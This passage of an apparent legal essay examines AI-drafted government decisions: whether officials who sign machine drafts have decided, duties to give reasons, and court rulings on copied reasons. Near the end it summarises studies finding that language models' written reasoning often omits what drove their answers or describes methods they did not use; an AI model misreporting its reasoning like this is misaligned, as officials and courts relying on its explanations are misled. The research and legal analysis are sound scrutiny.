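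An applicant can rarely prove that an officer did not make the decision. Karas (2026), in *AI and accountability*, notes that applicants must show how the technology affected their case but often cannot get the information to do so. According to Administrative Law Matters' *Reviewing the Use of Artificial Intelligence*, *Mehrara* entitles them to know "not much at all" about it. A court's finding on whether an officer decided therefore depends largely on the department's evidence, and applicants do better by attacking the reasons. That will be harder when a language model has written good reasons for an officer who never opened the file.

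### Why software is not a delegate

A department might reply that officials have always acted for ministers, so software could do the same. The usual authority is *Carltona*, a 1943 English case in which the Court of Appeal accepted that when Parliament gives a power to a minister, an authorised official in the minister's department can normally use it. The law treats the official's act as the minister's own. No minister could deal personally with every case, and the minister still answers to Parliament for what the officials do.

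In ordinary delegation, by contrast, the holder of a power formally passes it to someone else, usually under a statute that allows it. In *Pintarich*, the Commissioner of Taxation had delegated the power to cancel interest to a Deputy Commissioner, and Celantano had authority to act in the Deputy Commissioner's name.

Sales warns against assuming that either arrangement extends to an automated system, because legislators will very often not have had such systems in mind. The reasoning in *Carltona* also fits software badly. A minister relies on officials who can notice that a case is unusual, refuse an improper instruction, explain the decision afterwards and be disciplined for a bad one. A language model can produce the letter such an official would have written, but it has no duties to the minister or the applicant. Parliament can authorise a computer to make decisions, as Australia's has,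 but a department should not infer that permission from a general power to act through staff.

A tool that only helps a person decide avoids this problem. But Sales suggests that for its use to be lawful, the person may have to show that they meaningfully oversaw the decision, had the authority and competence to change it, and considered all the relevant data. A caseworker with a few minutes for each file would find that standard hard to meet.

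### A minister with 43 minutes

Ministers cannot delegate some of their powers, even to officials. Australia's Migration Act lets the immigration minister cancel a visa in the national interest without first hearing from the visa holder, but the minister must make that decision personally. The Federal Court of Australia's decision in *Carrascalao v Minister for Immigration and Border Protection* (2017) shows what "personally" requires.

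At 4:15 pm on 14 December 2016, the court quashed the minister's cancellation of two men's visas and ordered their immediate release from immigration detention. The department, which had expected to lose, prepared new files for the minister, of about 370 and 330 pages, and emailed them to his office at 7:37 and 7:43 pm. Each contained a draft statement of reasons for cancelling the visa again. The minister signed the first statement at 8:18 and the second at 8:25, without changing a word of either. The judges allowed a few minutes for printing and calculated that he had at most 43 minutes for both cases.

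The department had written the drafts in the minister's voice, including a declaration that he had "given full consideration to all of the information before me". The judges held that considering a case takes an "active intellectual process", and that words such as "noted" and "considered" should mean that the minister had actually formed those thoughts. They concluded that he had not had time to do so, given the size of the files and what was at stake for the men and their families. Neither he nor his chief of staff gave evidence, which made the judges more confident in this conclusion. They set aside both cancellations.

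The judges accepted that the minister did not have to read all 700 pages and could rely on his department's summaries. But they warned that a summary that leaves out something important may show that he did not consider the case properly, and that summarizing an argument can weaken it. In this case, the department had also told him to consider the attachments themselves. A machine-written summary would presumably have to meet at least the same standard.

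The court found that the minister had not actively thought about the cases as a whole, but had done so on particular points. Donnelly (2018) finds this paradoxical, but the two findings can be reconciled. The men had to prove each failing separately, and a minister with too little time to read a 370-page file may still have read a short letter in it.

Later cases show how much depends on how long the minister spends on a file. In the Federal Court of Australia's *Chetcuti v Minister for Immigration and Border Protection* (2019), the minister accepted that 11 minutes would have been too short for a file of about 130 pages, but argued that he could have started reading earlier. He had signed a record stating that he had considered the information provided "by, or on behalf of" Chetcuti, but there was none, because nobody had told Chetcuti that the minister was considering his case. Two of the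 judges concluded from this stock sentence that the minister had not paid enough attention to the file, and the court quashed the cancellation. In 2020, the same court dismissed a challenge to a cancellation that had taken the minister roughly an hour.

These are the nearest precedents for an official who signs a machine's draft unread, but they may not protect ordinary applicants as well. The judges in *Carrascalao* stressed that the minister had to act personally and that the men had no right to a hearing beforehand. A caseworker with a routine application may need much less time. The men could also prove the times to the minute from office emails and the minister's handwriting, but a visa applicant will rarely know how long a draft was open on an officer's screen.

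### Does signing amount to deciding?

A department could answer most of these worries by saying that the official signed, so the official decided. As an argument, it has three premises and a conclusion:

1. An official with the legal power signed the text, or sent it in their own name.
2. Whoever signs a text adopts what is in it.
3. Whoever adopts a text that announces an outcome has decided on that outcome.
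4. So the official decided.

This has considerable advantages. It gives the applicant an official's name, lets people rely on the letters they receive and spares courts from investigating what the official was thinking.

A letter can falsely imply that an official signed it. Pintarich's letter carried the printed name of a Deputy Commissioner who had neither signed it nor considered his request. The regulations made the missing signature irrelevant, but Pintarich could not tell from the name who, if anyone, had considered the interest he owed.

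Signing a text does not always amount to adopting its contents. In contract law, people are generally bound by terms they sign without reading, but the rights they sign away are their own. An official who signs a decision is using a power over someone else, and the law usually grants that power on the condition that the official considers the case. A minister's staff have normally studied the file before they draft, and under *Carltona* an authorised official's thinking can count as the minister's unless the power is a personal one. This is a fair defence of signing human drafts, but when a machine writes the draft, there may be nobody whose thinking could count.

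Even an official who has read and adopted the text may not have decided much. If officials almost always follow a tool's recommendation, their agreement adds little, and in the EU the tool's output may itself count as the decision.

The argument uses "decided" in two senses. It can mean that the state has acted and must stand by the letter until someone lawfully changes it. A signature or a name printed by a template is reason enough to hold the state to the letter in this sense. It can also mean that a person thought about the case, and a signature is weak evidence of that. Courts would do best to stop departments from denying that they acted, while leaving applicants free to prove that nobody thought about the case. This is close to Kerr's position, and it prevents a department from using its own officer's inattention as a defence. The state will sometimes have to honour a mistaken letter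 or go through a formal process to correct it, but the department chose the tool and could have read the letter.

The difference between an unlawful decision and no decision also has practical effects. In *Carrascalao*, the minister made a decision by circling "cancellation" on a form, but he made it unlawfully. An unlawful decision generally has practical effect until a court sets it aside, so everyone knows their position in the meantime. If there was never a decision, as in *Pintarich*, the department can disregard the letter without going to court, and the person's application is still pending.

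### Four ways of dividing the work

If the visa officer from the earlier example reads the file, concludes that the applicant's savings are too small and has the tool write up the refusal, the officer has made the decision under every test described above. That is still true if the letter includes the invented contradiction in the bank statements, a finding that nobody made. An error in the outcome would be more awkward, because if the officer means to grant a visa for one year and the tool writes three, an Australian department could cite *Pintarich* and argue that nobody had decided on three.

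The tool might instead draft both a grant and a refusal and let the officer choose. This improves on the files in *Carrascalao*, which contained draft reasons for only one result. But the minister in that case had a page listing four possible outcomes, and choosing one of them did not make up for the lack of time. An officer who compares two letters without opening the file is judging which letter is more persuasive, and both contain only the facts that the tool selected. To make the decision properly, the officer has to check both letters against the file.

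If the tool both recommends and drafts a refusal, the officer's role is harder to establish. An English court might ask whether the officer exercised real oversight or simply accepted the tool's result. A Canadian court would ask for evidence that an officer decided, and then examine the reasons. In the EU, the recommendation could itself count as the decision if officers almost always follow it. A high rate of agreement proves little about any one officer, who may have checked the file carefully and found the tool was right. But a department with a high rate has good reason to find out what its officers do before they agree. Experiments on human reviewers try to measure the same thing.

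Finally, the officer might sign without reading. An officer who knows that the letter is a refusal, and means to refuse, has probably made a decision, though *Carrascalao* suggests that the decision may well be unlawful. An officer who approves a batch of 200 letters without knowing which are grants and which refusals has reached no conclusion about any of the applicants. By the majority's test in *Pintarich*, all 200 applications may still be undecided, including those of people who have received a visa and booked a flight. By Kerr's test, all 200 letters are probably decisions, so the people who were refused can challenge the refusals in court, and the department cannot simply take back the grants.

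## The duty to give reasons

An officer who has clearly decided a case may still have to explain the decision to the applicant. Reasons are the stated findings, evidence and reasoning on which a decision is based. Many laws require officials to give them, though not for every decision and not always in much detail. Language models are very good at writing text that looks like reasons, so a department that uses one needs to know what the legal duty to give reasons is meant to achieve.

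### What reasons are for

Reasons let people understand a decision and work out whether to challenge it. A visa applicant who learns that her savings were too small can save more and reapply, or show that the officer misread a balance. A language model could help by putting a finding into plain words, or into the applicant's own language, where a caseworker might paste in statutory jargon. But the finding has to be true. An applicant who is given no reasons at least knows to ask for them, while one whose letter includes an invented contradiction in her bank statements may spend the few weeks she has for an appeal gathering evidence against something nobody found.

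A court needs reasons to review a decision, because it checks them against the evidence and the law. A machine-drafted statement of reasons helps the court only if it reports what the official actually found. Judges often infer that an official overlooked an argument because the reasons never mention it. A model that has the whole file can mention every argument in it, whether or not anyone weighed them, which can make overlooked arguments harder to detect.

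The third purpose is to discipline the official's thinking. An officer who has to write that someone's savings are too small must find the balance, find the amount the rules require and compare the two. Sometimes the attempt to write the reasons shows that refusal can't be justified. American judges say that such an opinion "won't write". But a language model will nearly always produce reasons to refuse when asked, and it will usually produce reasons to grant from the same file. An official can recover some of the discipline by writing down the findings before using the model, or by asking it for the best evidence against the proposed outcome. Even then, a court may ask whether the reasons are really the official's own.

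### When officials must give them

English common law imposes no general duty to give reasons. Conticelli, in *Administrative Decisions Affecting Individuals*, explains that in the UK, whether fairness requires reasons depends on the circumstances. The House of Lords took that approach in *Doody* (1993), requiring the Home Secretary to disclose his reasoning because a prisoner who knew only the length of his term had almost no way to tell whether the decision was flawed. Many statutes and regulations impose specific duties to give reasons, for example in planning and immigration. Where a duty exists, the reasons must be intelligible and adequate, and in a 2004 planning case the Lords said that they must explain the conclusions on the main disputed issues.

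Australia also started without a general right to reasons. In *Public Service Board of NSW v Osmond* (1986), a state public servant had missed a promotion, and the board dismissed his appeal and refused to say why. The High Court held that the common law gave him no such right and that only a parliament could create one.

The federal parliament had already created a duty to give reasons, though it did not cover a state body like the board. Section 13 of the Administrative Decisions (Judicial Review) Act 1977 lets a person who could challenge a federal decision under the Act demand a written statement that sets out the findings on material questions of fact, refers to the evidence behind them and gives the reasons for the decision. Jordan (2005), in *Obtaining reasons for decision*, calls this possibly the Act's greatest virtue, since people can get reasons without first going to court. However,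 a schedule to the Act lists decisions to which section 13 does not apply (Federal Register of Legislation, 2023).

Canadian law also requires reasons only in some circumstances, but its courts set a high standard for the reasons officials do give. The leading case, *Vavilov* (2019), concerned a man born in Toronto whose parents turned out to be Russian spies. The registrar of citizenship cancelled his citizenship certificate under an exception for the children of foreign governments' representatives and employees. The Supreme Court of Canada found this unreasonable, partly because the registrar had not dealt with strong arguments that the exception covered only people with diplomatic privileges and immunities.

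*Vavilov* requires a rational chain of analysis that fits the facts and the law and meaningfully addresses the person's central arguments. The court also required "responsive justification", which means that the harsher a decision's consequences for someone, the more thoroughly the reasons must justify it. Officials need not write like judges or answer every point, but merely mentioning an argument does not count as answering it.

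The EU has the broadest written duty. Article 41 of its Charter of Fundamental Rights obliges the administration to give reasons for its decisions, and Article 296 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union requires legal acts, from regulations to individual decisions, to state the reasons on which they are based. Both provisions bind the EU's own institutions. National ministries mostly follow national law, but the EU's Court of Justice has required them to give reasons when they refuse someone a right that EU law protects. It did so in *Heylens* (1987), after the French authorities refused to recognise a Belgian football trainer's diploma.

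In the United States, the Administrative Procedure Act generally entitles people to a brief statement of the grounds when an agency denies their written application. A more demanding standard comes from *State Farm* (1983). The federal road safety agency had dropped a requirement for airbags or automatic seat belts in new cars because manufacturers planned to meet it mostly with automatic belts that people could detach. It never explained why it had not simply required airbags. The Supreme Court held that an agency must examine the relevant data and show a "rational connection between the facts found and the choice made", and that its lawyers could not supply the missing explanation in court. Judges apply the same standard to individual decisions, so an American agency that uses a model to draft a regulation or a refusal must be able to show that connection.

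### Oral reasons in Australia's tribunal

A bill before the Australian Parliament, the Administrative and Judicial Review Legislation Amendment Bill 2026, would loosen the duty in migration cases. The Administrative Review Tribunal, which carries out merits review of federal decisions, currently gives written reasons in these cases. According to the Asylum Seeker Resource Centre's *Submission to Senate Legal and Constitutional Affairs Committee* (2026), the bill would let tribunal members give their decision and reasons orally after an in-person hearing. They would have to provide written reasons only if the applicant or the immigration department asked for them.

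The argument for the change is the tribunal's backlog. Wallace (2026), in *Administrative and Judicial Review Legislation Amendment Bill 2026*, told Parliament that the tribunal had more than 131,000 cases on hand at the end of May, about twice as many as five years earlier. Wallace, an opposition member who supports the bill, said that written reasons would stay compulsory in social security, veterans', aged care and disability insurance cases. In the Parliament of Australia's *Administrative Review Tribunal and Other Legislation Amendment Bill 2025* (2025), a Senate committee had already recommended that more reasons be given orally, with written reasons available on request.

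The timetable would be tight for applicants who want to go to court. They would have 14 days to ask for written reasons, and the tribunal would ordinarily have another 14 to produce them. But the 35 days for seeking judicial review would run from the oral decision, so an applicant who used the full 14 days and waited another 14 for the reasons would have a week left to identify a legal error and find a lawyer. The Asylum Seeker Resource Centre points out that since September 2025 the lawyer must also certify that the case has reasonable prospects, which is hard to do without the reasons. Taylor (2026) reports in *Law Council of Australia notes equity issues in ART reform bill* that the Law Council also raised concerns about written reasons on request.

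Neither the Asylum Seeker Resource Centre nor Wallace mentions any change to section 13 or to the reasons the original decision-maker must give. The Australian Government Solicitor (2026) did not list the bill among those that had passed both houses by 20 August.

One advantage of spoken reasons is that a tribunal member who explains a decision at the end of a hearing probably has to know the case. Written reasons are more open to machine drafting, because a busy member with two weeks to produce them might well give a tool the recording and ask for a polished statement. An applicant would then need the recording to check that the written reasons match those the member gave at the hearing.

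### A kiosk licence in eleven legal systems

The *Italian Journal of Public Law* published the most direct comparison of how these duties might apply to AI. In it, Zußner and Wang (*Case 2*, 2026) and contributors from nine other legal systems considered the same imaginary case. Ms Tramp applies for a licence to sell newspapers and maps from a kiosk. The local authority runs an AI program that weighs matters such as traffic, population density and her professional circumstances, and the program produces a negative opinion. The authority refuses the licence, saying only that granting it "would be contrary to the public interest", and will not let her see the program.

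The contributors on Austria, the Netherlands and the EU all thought these reasons inadequate. China's contributor, Xixin Wang, reached a similar view from a real 2021 case in which a housing bureau refused a licence to sell bottled gas. The bureau kept repeating that gas is flammable, explosive and a matter of public safety. This was true, but the court held that the bureau had produced no evidence that this applicant failed to meet the legal conditions. Language models are prone to the same fault, because a general statement about gas is nearly always a likely continuation of the text.

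The contributors differed more on whether the authority could supply better reasons once Ms Tramp had sued. Those writing on Austria, China, the EU and the United States thought it could not. A Dutch court might annul the decision but leave the refusal in effect if the authority repaired its reasoning during the case. Italian courts have accepted explanatory notes, and German law lets an authority add missing reasons if they are the ones it had at the time. For the UK, Gordon Anthony wrote that a court may allow later evidence that clarifies a decision but should not allow evidence that changes its basis. Anthony thought a judge might be more flexible if the authority could explain how the program had balanced the factors.

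The study reports scholars' predictions about an invented case and leaves out Canada and Australia, but it gives some support to the view that existing duties will carry over. Conticelli compared the answers to this case with those to another about a fully automated refusal of a pandemic bonus. She found that almost no legal system treated learning software differently from software that follows fixed rules, and that the scholars' worry was about full automation. This also means that few of these legal systems have a rule designed for text that is fluent but wrong.

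### Reasons for a decision and explanations of a system

Ms Tramp wanted to know why she could not have the licence and to see how the program worked. The first request calls for reasons that connect the law and the facts of her case to the outcome, while the second calls for a description of the software. An authority could disclose all its code without telling her anything about the public interest, or fully explain the refusal without mentioning software.

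The German contributors to Zußner and Wang doubted that source code would satisfy the duty to give reasons, because few people can read it and learning software does not follow clear rules. Italian courts have nevertheless ordered authorities to disclose source code. In the United States, Ms Tramp would probably learn nothing about a program built by a private company, since courts have protected vendors' trade secrets. American credit rules offer a better model for what the reasons should contain. A lender must give the specific reasons it used, and may not just say that the applicant's score was too low. By analogy, an authority would not be giving a reason if it said only that its system had recommended refusal.

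A technical account is especially unhelpful for a language model, because the model assigns probabilities to tokens whether the letter it produces is accurate or invented. Ms Tramp would learn more from the department's standard prompt, the documents the model received and whether the model recommended an outcome or only worded one. Under Dutch case law, authorities must disclose on their own initiative the data and choices specific to a decision, but need provide the general data behind a system only if someone asks for them and needs them for an appeal. This distinction fits language models fairly well, since the prompt and the case file would seem to fall under the first rule and the model's training data under the second.

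In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the EU's Court of Justice set out what a useful explanation contains. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check. The GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. The court held that the credit agency had to explain, in concise and intelligible terms, the procedure and principles it had actually applied to the customer's data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, but it might be enough to say how far different personal data would have changed the result. If the agency claimed the information was a trade secret, it had to give the information to the data protection authority or the court, which would weigh the competing interests.

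Explaining how a different fact would have changed the result is easy for a scoring formula and harder for a language model. A department could rerun the visa file through its tool with the applicant's savings changed from $4,000 to $8,000, but the tool's answers vary from run to run. Suppose it recommends refusal in 90 of 100 runs with $4,000 and in 30 of 100 with $8,000. The savings clearly influence the recommendation, but the test doesn't show whether the law lets the officer require $8,000 or whether the applicant's balance was really $4,000. She might win on either point. The ruling also concerned only automated decisions under Article 22 of the GDPR, so it may not cover letters that a model only worded.

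Article 86 of the EU's AI Act comes closer to combining the two kinds of account. It lets a person obtain a clear explanation of the part an AI system played in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right applies when an organisation bases the decision on the output of certain high-risk systems and the decision has legal or similarly serious effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. High-risk uses include assessing eligibility for public benefits and helping to examine visa applications. Kiosk licences are not on the list, and Leonardo Parona, the EU contributor to the kiosk study, doubted that Article 86 would help Ms Tramp. The Act also exempts some systems that perform only narrow procedural or preparatory tasks, and a department would probably argue that a drafting tool is one of them.

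The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for Article 86. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules that classify systems as high-risk, to 2 December 2027 at the latest for uses such as benefits and visas. Article 86 is in a different chapter, but it applies only to high-risk systems. Anyone who relies on it before December 2027 will therefore probably face a dispute over whether the classification is in force.

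*Reasoned A(I)dministration*, written when the Act was still a draft, concluded that the EU's duty to give reasons was a useful starting point for automated administration but left several matters unclear, and that neither data protection law nor the draft filled the gaps. The final Act added a right to an explanation, but only for the listed uses. In Australia, the information commissioner's office is preparing guidance on openness about automated decisions. Two committees of the New South Wales Law Society wanted the guidance to cover more than the content of the required disclosures, according to the society's journal, LSJ (2026). They asked for plain-language explanations and for notices that tell people whether they can seek review, and by when.

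### One refusal written three ways

Ms Tramp's case is a convenient one for seeing what adequate reasons look like on the page. Suppose that a local bylaw allows the council to refuse a kiosk that would leave less than 2 metres of clear pavement. Hers would leave 1.6 metres. She has asked for an exception and sent in a survey showing that few people walk past. The council could simply use boilerplate:

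> We have refused your application for a street trading licence. Granting it would be contrary to the public interest.

Or an officer could ask a language model for a courteous refusal and give it little else to work with:

> Thank you for your application. We have carefully considered all the information you provided, including your pedestrian survey. We recognise the contribution that small traders make to our community, but we must balance this against the need to keep public spaces safe and accessible. After weighing all the relevant factors, we have concluded that your proposal does not meet our policy objectives at this time.

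This letter is much more pleasant to receive than the boilerplate but tells her almost nothing more. The council could send the same letter to a café that wanted a late licence if it changed "pedestrian survey" to "noise assessment". The council says that it considered her evidence but does not say what it thought of the survey. The letter contains none of the findings of fact that an Australian statement under section 13 must include, and none of the answers that *Vavilov* requires. It may also do more harm than the boilerplate, because she could mistake it for an explanation and give up.

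In the next version, bold type marks the sentences that make the reasons adequate:

> We have refused your application for a kiosk at 14 Station Road. **Bylaw 12 allows us to refuse a kiosk that would leave less than 2 metres of clear pavement. Our inspector measured the pavement on 3 March and found it 3.4 metres wide. Your kiosk is 1.8 metres deep, so it would leave 1.6 metres.** You asked for an exception because your survey counted only 40 pedestrians an hour. **We accept that count, but you made it on a Sunday, and on weekdays about 300 pupils walk past on their way to the school next door. With your kiosk there, they would have to step into the road to pass one another, so we have not made an exception.** A kiosk no more than 1.4 metres deep would comply with the bylaw. You can appeal to the licensing tribunal within 28 days.

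The marked sentences state the rule, the facts and how the council applied the rule to them, and they answer her main argument. She can measure the pavement herself, or ask the school how many pupils use that side of the street. A court can check whether the bylaw contains the rule the council cites. The sentence about a shallower kiosk is the sort of information the court meant in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. It is helpful and no burden to the council, but the refusal would be adequately reasoned without it. The appeal details matter a great deal to her, but they are not reasons.

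A language model could have written the third letter as easily as the second, given the inspector's note, the survey and the bylaw. Without the note, it could have produced the same letter by making up the 3.4 metres, and nobody could tell from the page whether the distance had been measured. But an officer can check every marked sentence before sending the letter, using the bylaw, the inspection record, the application, the survey or the school's figures. An officer could read the generic letter carefully and find no mistake, because it contains nothing to look up.

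## Whether machine-written reasons can be the official's own

A refusal letter can give adequate reasons that had nothing to do with the refusal. Suppose the officer who handled Ms Tramp's kiosk application turned it down because he believed, wrongly, that the council had stopped licensing traders in Station Road. He then uses a language model to draft the refusal letter from the file, which contains Bylaw 12 and the inspector's measurements. The letter says that her kiosk would leave too little pavement. Everything in it is true, and she can check it. But the officer never thought about the pavement, and the letter omits his actual reason, which was a mistake. If she applies again with a shallower kiosk, he will refuse her again because he still believes that the council has stopped licensing traders there.

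### Justifying an outcome and reporting a decision

The objection to such letters can be set out in steps:

1. A statement of reasons must give the grounds on which the official actually made the decision.
2. A language model that receives a file and an outcome writes whatever would plausibly justify that outcome.
3. Such a text is a justification of the outcome. It does not report anybody's grounds.
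4. So a machine-written text cannot be the official's reasons.

The first premise is close to what the law already requires. Australia's section 13 entitles people to the reasons for the decision, and a different set of good reasons would not satisfy it. Whether the second premise holds depends on the prompt. If the officer types only "refuse this application", the model has to supply the grounds. If he types that the kiosk would leave 1.6 metres, that the bylaw requires 2, and that the applicant's survey missed the schoolchildren, the model can report his grounds, and its role is closer to a typist's. It may still add a ground of its own, because refusal letters often contain several.

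Defenders of machine drafting reply that an official who checks a draft, agrees with it and signs it makes its reasons their own. Ministers do this with civil servants' drafts and judges with their clerks' drafts, and few people would call a minister's reasons false because a civil servant chose the words.

The reply is right that the official need not be the author. But checking a draft establishes only that its grounds are good, while the first premise is about whether they were the official's grounds. The kiosk officer could compare the letter with the bylaw and the inspection record, find no mistake and honestly agree with all of it. Approving of the letter would not make its reasons his, but they would become his if he concluded, before the council issued the decision, that he would refuse the kiosk for the pavement alone. A clerk or civil servant has usually talked to the person who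 decides and can say later what that person thought, whereas the model has only what the officer typed.

### How courts treat copied reasons

Judges faced a similar problem when word processors made it easy to paste one side's arguments into a ruling. The Supreme Court of Canada was the most tolerant of this. In *Cojocaru* (2013), a case about a baby injured during birth, the trial judge had copied 321 of the 368 paragraphs in his reasons almost word for word from the family's submissions, with changes such as replacing "it is submitted" with "I have concluded".

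The Supreme Court refused to set the judgment aside for copying. Slaw's *Judicial Copying in Reasons for Judgment Isn't Wrong of Itself* (2013) reproduces much of the ruling. Chief Justice McLachlin presumed that judges do their job unless cogent evidence shows otherwise. The copying would have to persuade a reasonable person who knew the circumstances that the judge had failed to think the case through and decide it independently. She noted that judges borrow from law clerks, textbooks and the parties, often without saying so. In her view, acknowledging the source would have proved little, since a judge can attribute a passage without having thought about it. The court did find serious errors in parts of the judgment, and it left the family with a judgment against only one defendant.

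The English Court of Appeal criticised the practice much more harshly in the same month. In *Crinion v IG Markets*, a trading firm had sued a father and son over losses of more than €2 million. The judge wrote his judgment by editing the Word file of the firm's closing submissions, and 94% of the judgment came from that file, according to UK Human Rights Blog's *Electronic plagiarism?* (2013). Lord Justice Underhill called this "thoroughly bad practice". Sir Stephen Sedley said that the main purpose of a judgment is to explain to the losing side why they lost. The court still dismissed the appeal because it found just enough of the judge's own material to show that he had dealt with the defence. According to the digest in New Law Journal's *IG Markets Ltd v Crinion and another* (2013), a judge may borrow even the reasoning that decides the case, with proper acknowledgement and clear signs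 of independent judgment.

*Kemsley v Cambridgeshire County Council* shows a limit to English courts' tolerance of copied reasons. An employment tribunal had rejected a redundancy claim in reasons that the claimant estimated were about 90% copied. Legal Futures' *Tribunal "copied most of ruling" from one side's submissions* reports that Mr Justice Bourne, hearing the appeal, accepted that the tribunal's small changes of wording suggested some thought. But the tribunal had ignored the claimant's arguments on important issues, and he ordered a complete rehearing of a case that had already taken six days.

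Australian judges have been stricter, at least with tribunals. In the Federal Court of Australia's *LVR (WA) Pty Ltd v Administrative Appeals Tribunal* (2012), two companies disputed about $22 million in tax and penalties. The tribunal dismissed their applications because they had not filed documents as directed. It copied about 95% of its reasons verbatim from the tax commissioner's submissions. Most of the submissions took no account of a new affidavit responding to the complaints about the documents, and the tribunal left out two later paragraphs that did discuss it. The judges inferred that the tribunal had not considered the affidavit and set its decision aside. They said copying on this scale raised a serious concern in itself, but did not decide whether the copying alone would have been enough to set the decision aside.

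In *Ultimate Vision Inventions Pty Ltd v Innovation and Science Australia* (2023), the Federal Court of Australia overturned a tribunal's decision because of copying. The tribunal had reproduced 64 of the 67 paragraphs of a government body's submissions, including a misspelling of "field" as "filed". The first judge saw signs of independent thought, because the tribunal had rearranged the paragraphs and said that it had analysed the evidence thoroughly. Three appeal judges disagreed, saying that the rearrangement showed only that somebody had thought about the order, and that the claim of thorough analysis had "the air of formulaic incantation". They sent the case back to be heard by a different tribunal member. Hearsay's *Decision Set Aside on Appeal for Uncritical ‘Cut and Paste’* reports that in 2024 the same court set aside a judge's ruling for uncritical copying.

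None of these courts objected to borrowed words in themselves. The Canadian judges looked for evidence that the judge had not thought about the case, the English ones wanted the loser's arguments answered, and the Australian ones asked whether the tribunal had carried out its own review. An officer who reorders a machine's draft and corrects a date would have little evidence of their own review to show an Australian court. A draft that fairly set out both sides might not help either. According to Watson Hamilton (2012), the judge in *University of Alberta v Chang* (2012) had pasted together passages from both parties' written arguments, and Alberta's Court of Appeal still ordered the parties to argue the matters again. The Supreme Court's more lenient ruling in *Cojocaru* came six months later, so other Canadian courts might not follow *Chang*.

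Some passages matter more than others. In *LVR*, the Federal Court of Australia listed nine considerations for standard paragraphs, including whether the copied material was controversial, up to date and used to assess the applicant's own circumstances or credibility. In the visa letter, nobody would object to a machine-drafted summary of the immigration rules, but a court would look hardest at the claim that the applicant's bank statements contradict her employer's reference.

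It would have more difficulty proving where that sentence came from. Sedley remarked that information technology had made copying "seductively easy" and also embarrassingly easy to demonstrate. In the copying cases, a lawyer could lay the ruling beside the submissions. Generating a letter with a language model is also easy, but the new letter has no original to compare it with. The department may still know how the letter was written. In *LVR*, the Federal Court of Australia criticised the tax commissioner for failing to explain the extent of the copying to the first judge. The court expects government bodies to behave as model litigants, which requires more than obeying its rules. An Australian department defending a machine-drafted decision would presumably have to disclose how it was drafted if that bore on whether anyone had considered the case.

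A language model has no stake in the result, unlike the opponents of the losing side who wrote most of the copied texts in these cases. But a model told to write a refusal produces a case for refusal, much as a lawyer would. Some American judges announce who has won and leave the winner's lawyers to draft the findings of fact. In *Anderson v Bessemer City* (1985), the US Supreme Court criticised this practice, partly because lawyers who know they have won may exaggerate, but it still treated the findings as the judge's own. A federal appeals court was stricter in *Bright v Westmoreland County* (2004), where the judge had adopted one side's proposed opinion almost verbatim. The appeals court distinguished findings of fact from an opinion, which should prove to the parties that the judge "actively wrestled" with their arguments.

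### Reasons supplied afterwards

Courts are also suspicious of reasons that appear only after someone has sued. In *Ermakov* (1995), a man who had left Greece with his family asked Westminster council in London for housing. He said relatives had harassed the family in Greece, but the council was not satisfied that this had happened and refused. After he went to court, the housing officer swore that the real reason was that the family could reasonably have stayed in Greece even if the harassment had happened. The English Court of Appeal would not let the council rely on this new reason and quashed the decision. Officials may give later evidence to clarify their reasons and, exceptionally, to correct or add to them, but a court should be very cautious about evidence that contradicts them.

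American law reaches a similar result through *SEC v Chenery* (1943). The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, had stopped a company's managers from profiting on shares they bought while the company was reorganising. It relied on principles courts had developed for people in positions of trust. The Supreme Court held that those principles did not support the order and refused to uphold it on any ground the commission itself had not used. The commission made the same order again, this time relying on its own expertise and the statute, and the court upheld it in 1947.

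Both rules hold the state to the text it issued. If a model adds the contradiction about the bank statements and the officer misses it, the officer will struggle to convince an English judge that the letter misstates why the applicant lost. An American agency cannot make up for a bad machine-written explanation by having its lawyers write a better one. Departments therefore have a strong practical reason to read their drafts.

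But both rules depend on when the reasons are produced, and a language model changes that. Officials used to need time, and often lawyers, to build a good case for a poorly reasoned decision, so they tended to invent grounds after someone had challenged it. A model can supply the same case in seconds, before the letter goes out. The invented grounds then appear in the decision itself, where neither *Ermakov* nor *Chenery* gives a judge any reason to suspect them.

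### Whether a model's explanation matches what drove its answer

An official might hope to solve this by asking the tool why it recommended refusal. Many current models also write out their reasoning before they answer. That text looks like a record of how the model reached its answer, and researchers have tested whether it is.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured a particular answer. When the hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint was on average longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so length and detail are poor signs of honesty.

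For *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025), Arcuschin and colleagues asked models pairs of opposite questions without planting any hints. For example, they asked whether one place is south of another, then whether the second is south of the first. Some models repeatedly answered yes to both and gave a plausible argument each time. They found this pattern in 13% of the pairs for GPT-4o mini but only 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it reasoned at length.

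In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic examined the internal calculations of Claude 3.5 Haiku. To add 36 and 59, the model estimated the rough size of the total along one path and worked out the last digit along another. When asked how it had done the sum, it described carrying the one, the method taught in school. When the researchers gave it a calculation that was too hard for it and suggested an answer, the model worked backwards from the suggestion to pick an intermediate figure that would lead there. An official who tells a model to draft a refusal is likewise suggesting the answer before the model produces the reasons.

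But when METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, repeated the hint experiment in 2025 with hints so complicated that a model had to work them out in writing, the written reasoning nearly always revealed them. Models seem to disclose an influence more reliably when they cannot use it without writing it down. An ordinary visa refusal may not be hard enough to require written reasoning. These experiments also used models from 2024 and 2025, and mostly puzzles and exam questions, so the percentages should not be applied to the tool a department uses now.

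Why a tool recommended a decision matters only if the official relied on the recommendation. An officer who refused an application because she decided that the applicant's savings were too small has her own grounds, so the tool's inner workings are irrelevant. But if she refused because the tool recommended it, her only grounds are whatever led to the recommendation, and she cannot reliably find those out by asking the tool.

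### Nevada's referees and the duty to think

In Nevada, people who lose a claim for unemployment benefits can appeal to a referee, a state employee who hears evidence and then writes a decision. The state has bought a tool built by Google that goes through the hearing material, checks it against the law and writes a ruling for the referee to sign. The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical* reported in early 2026 that the state's employment agency would start using the tool within weeks, at a total cost of $2.6 million.

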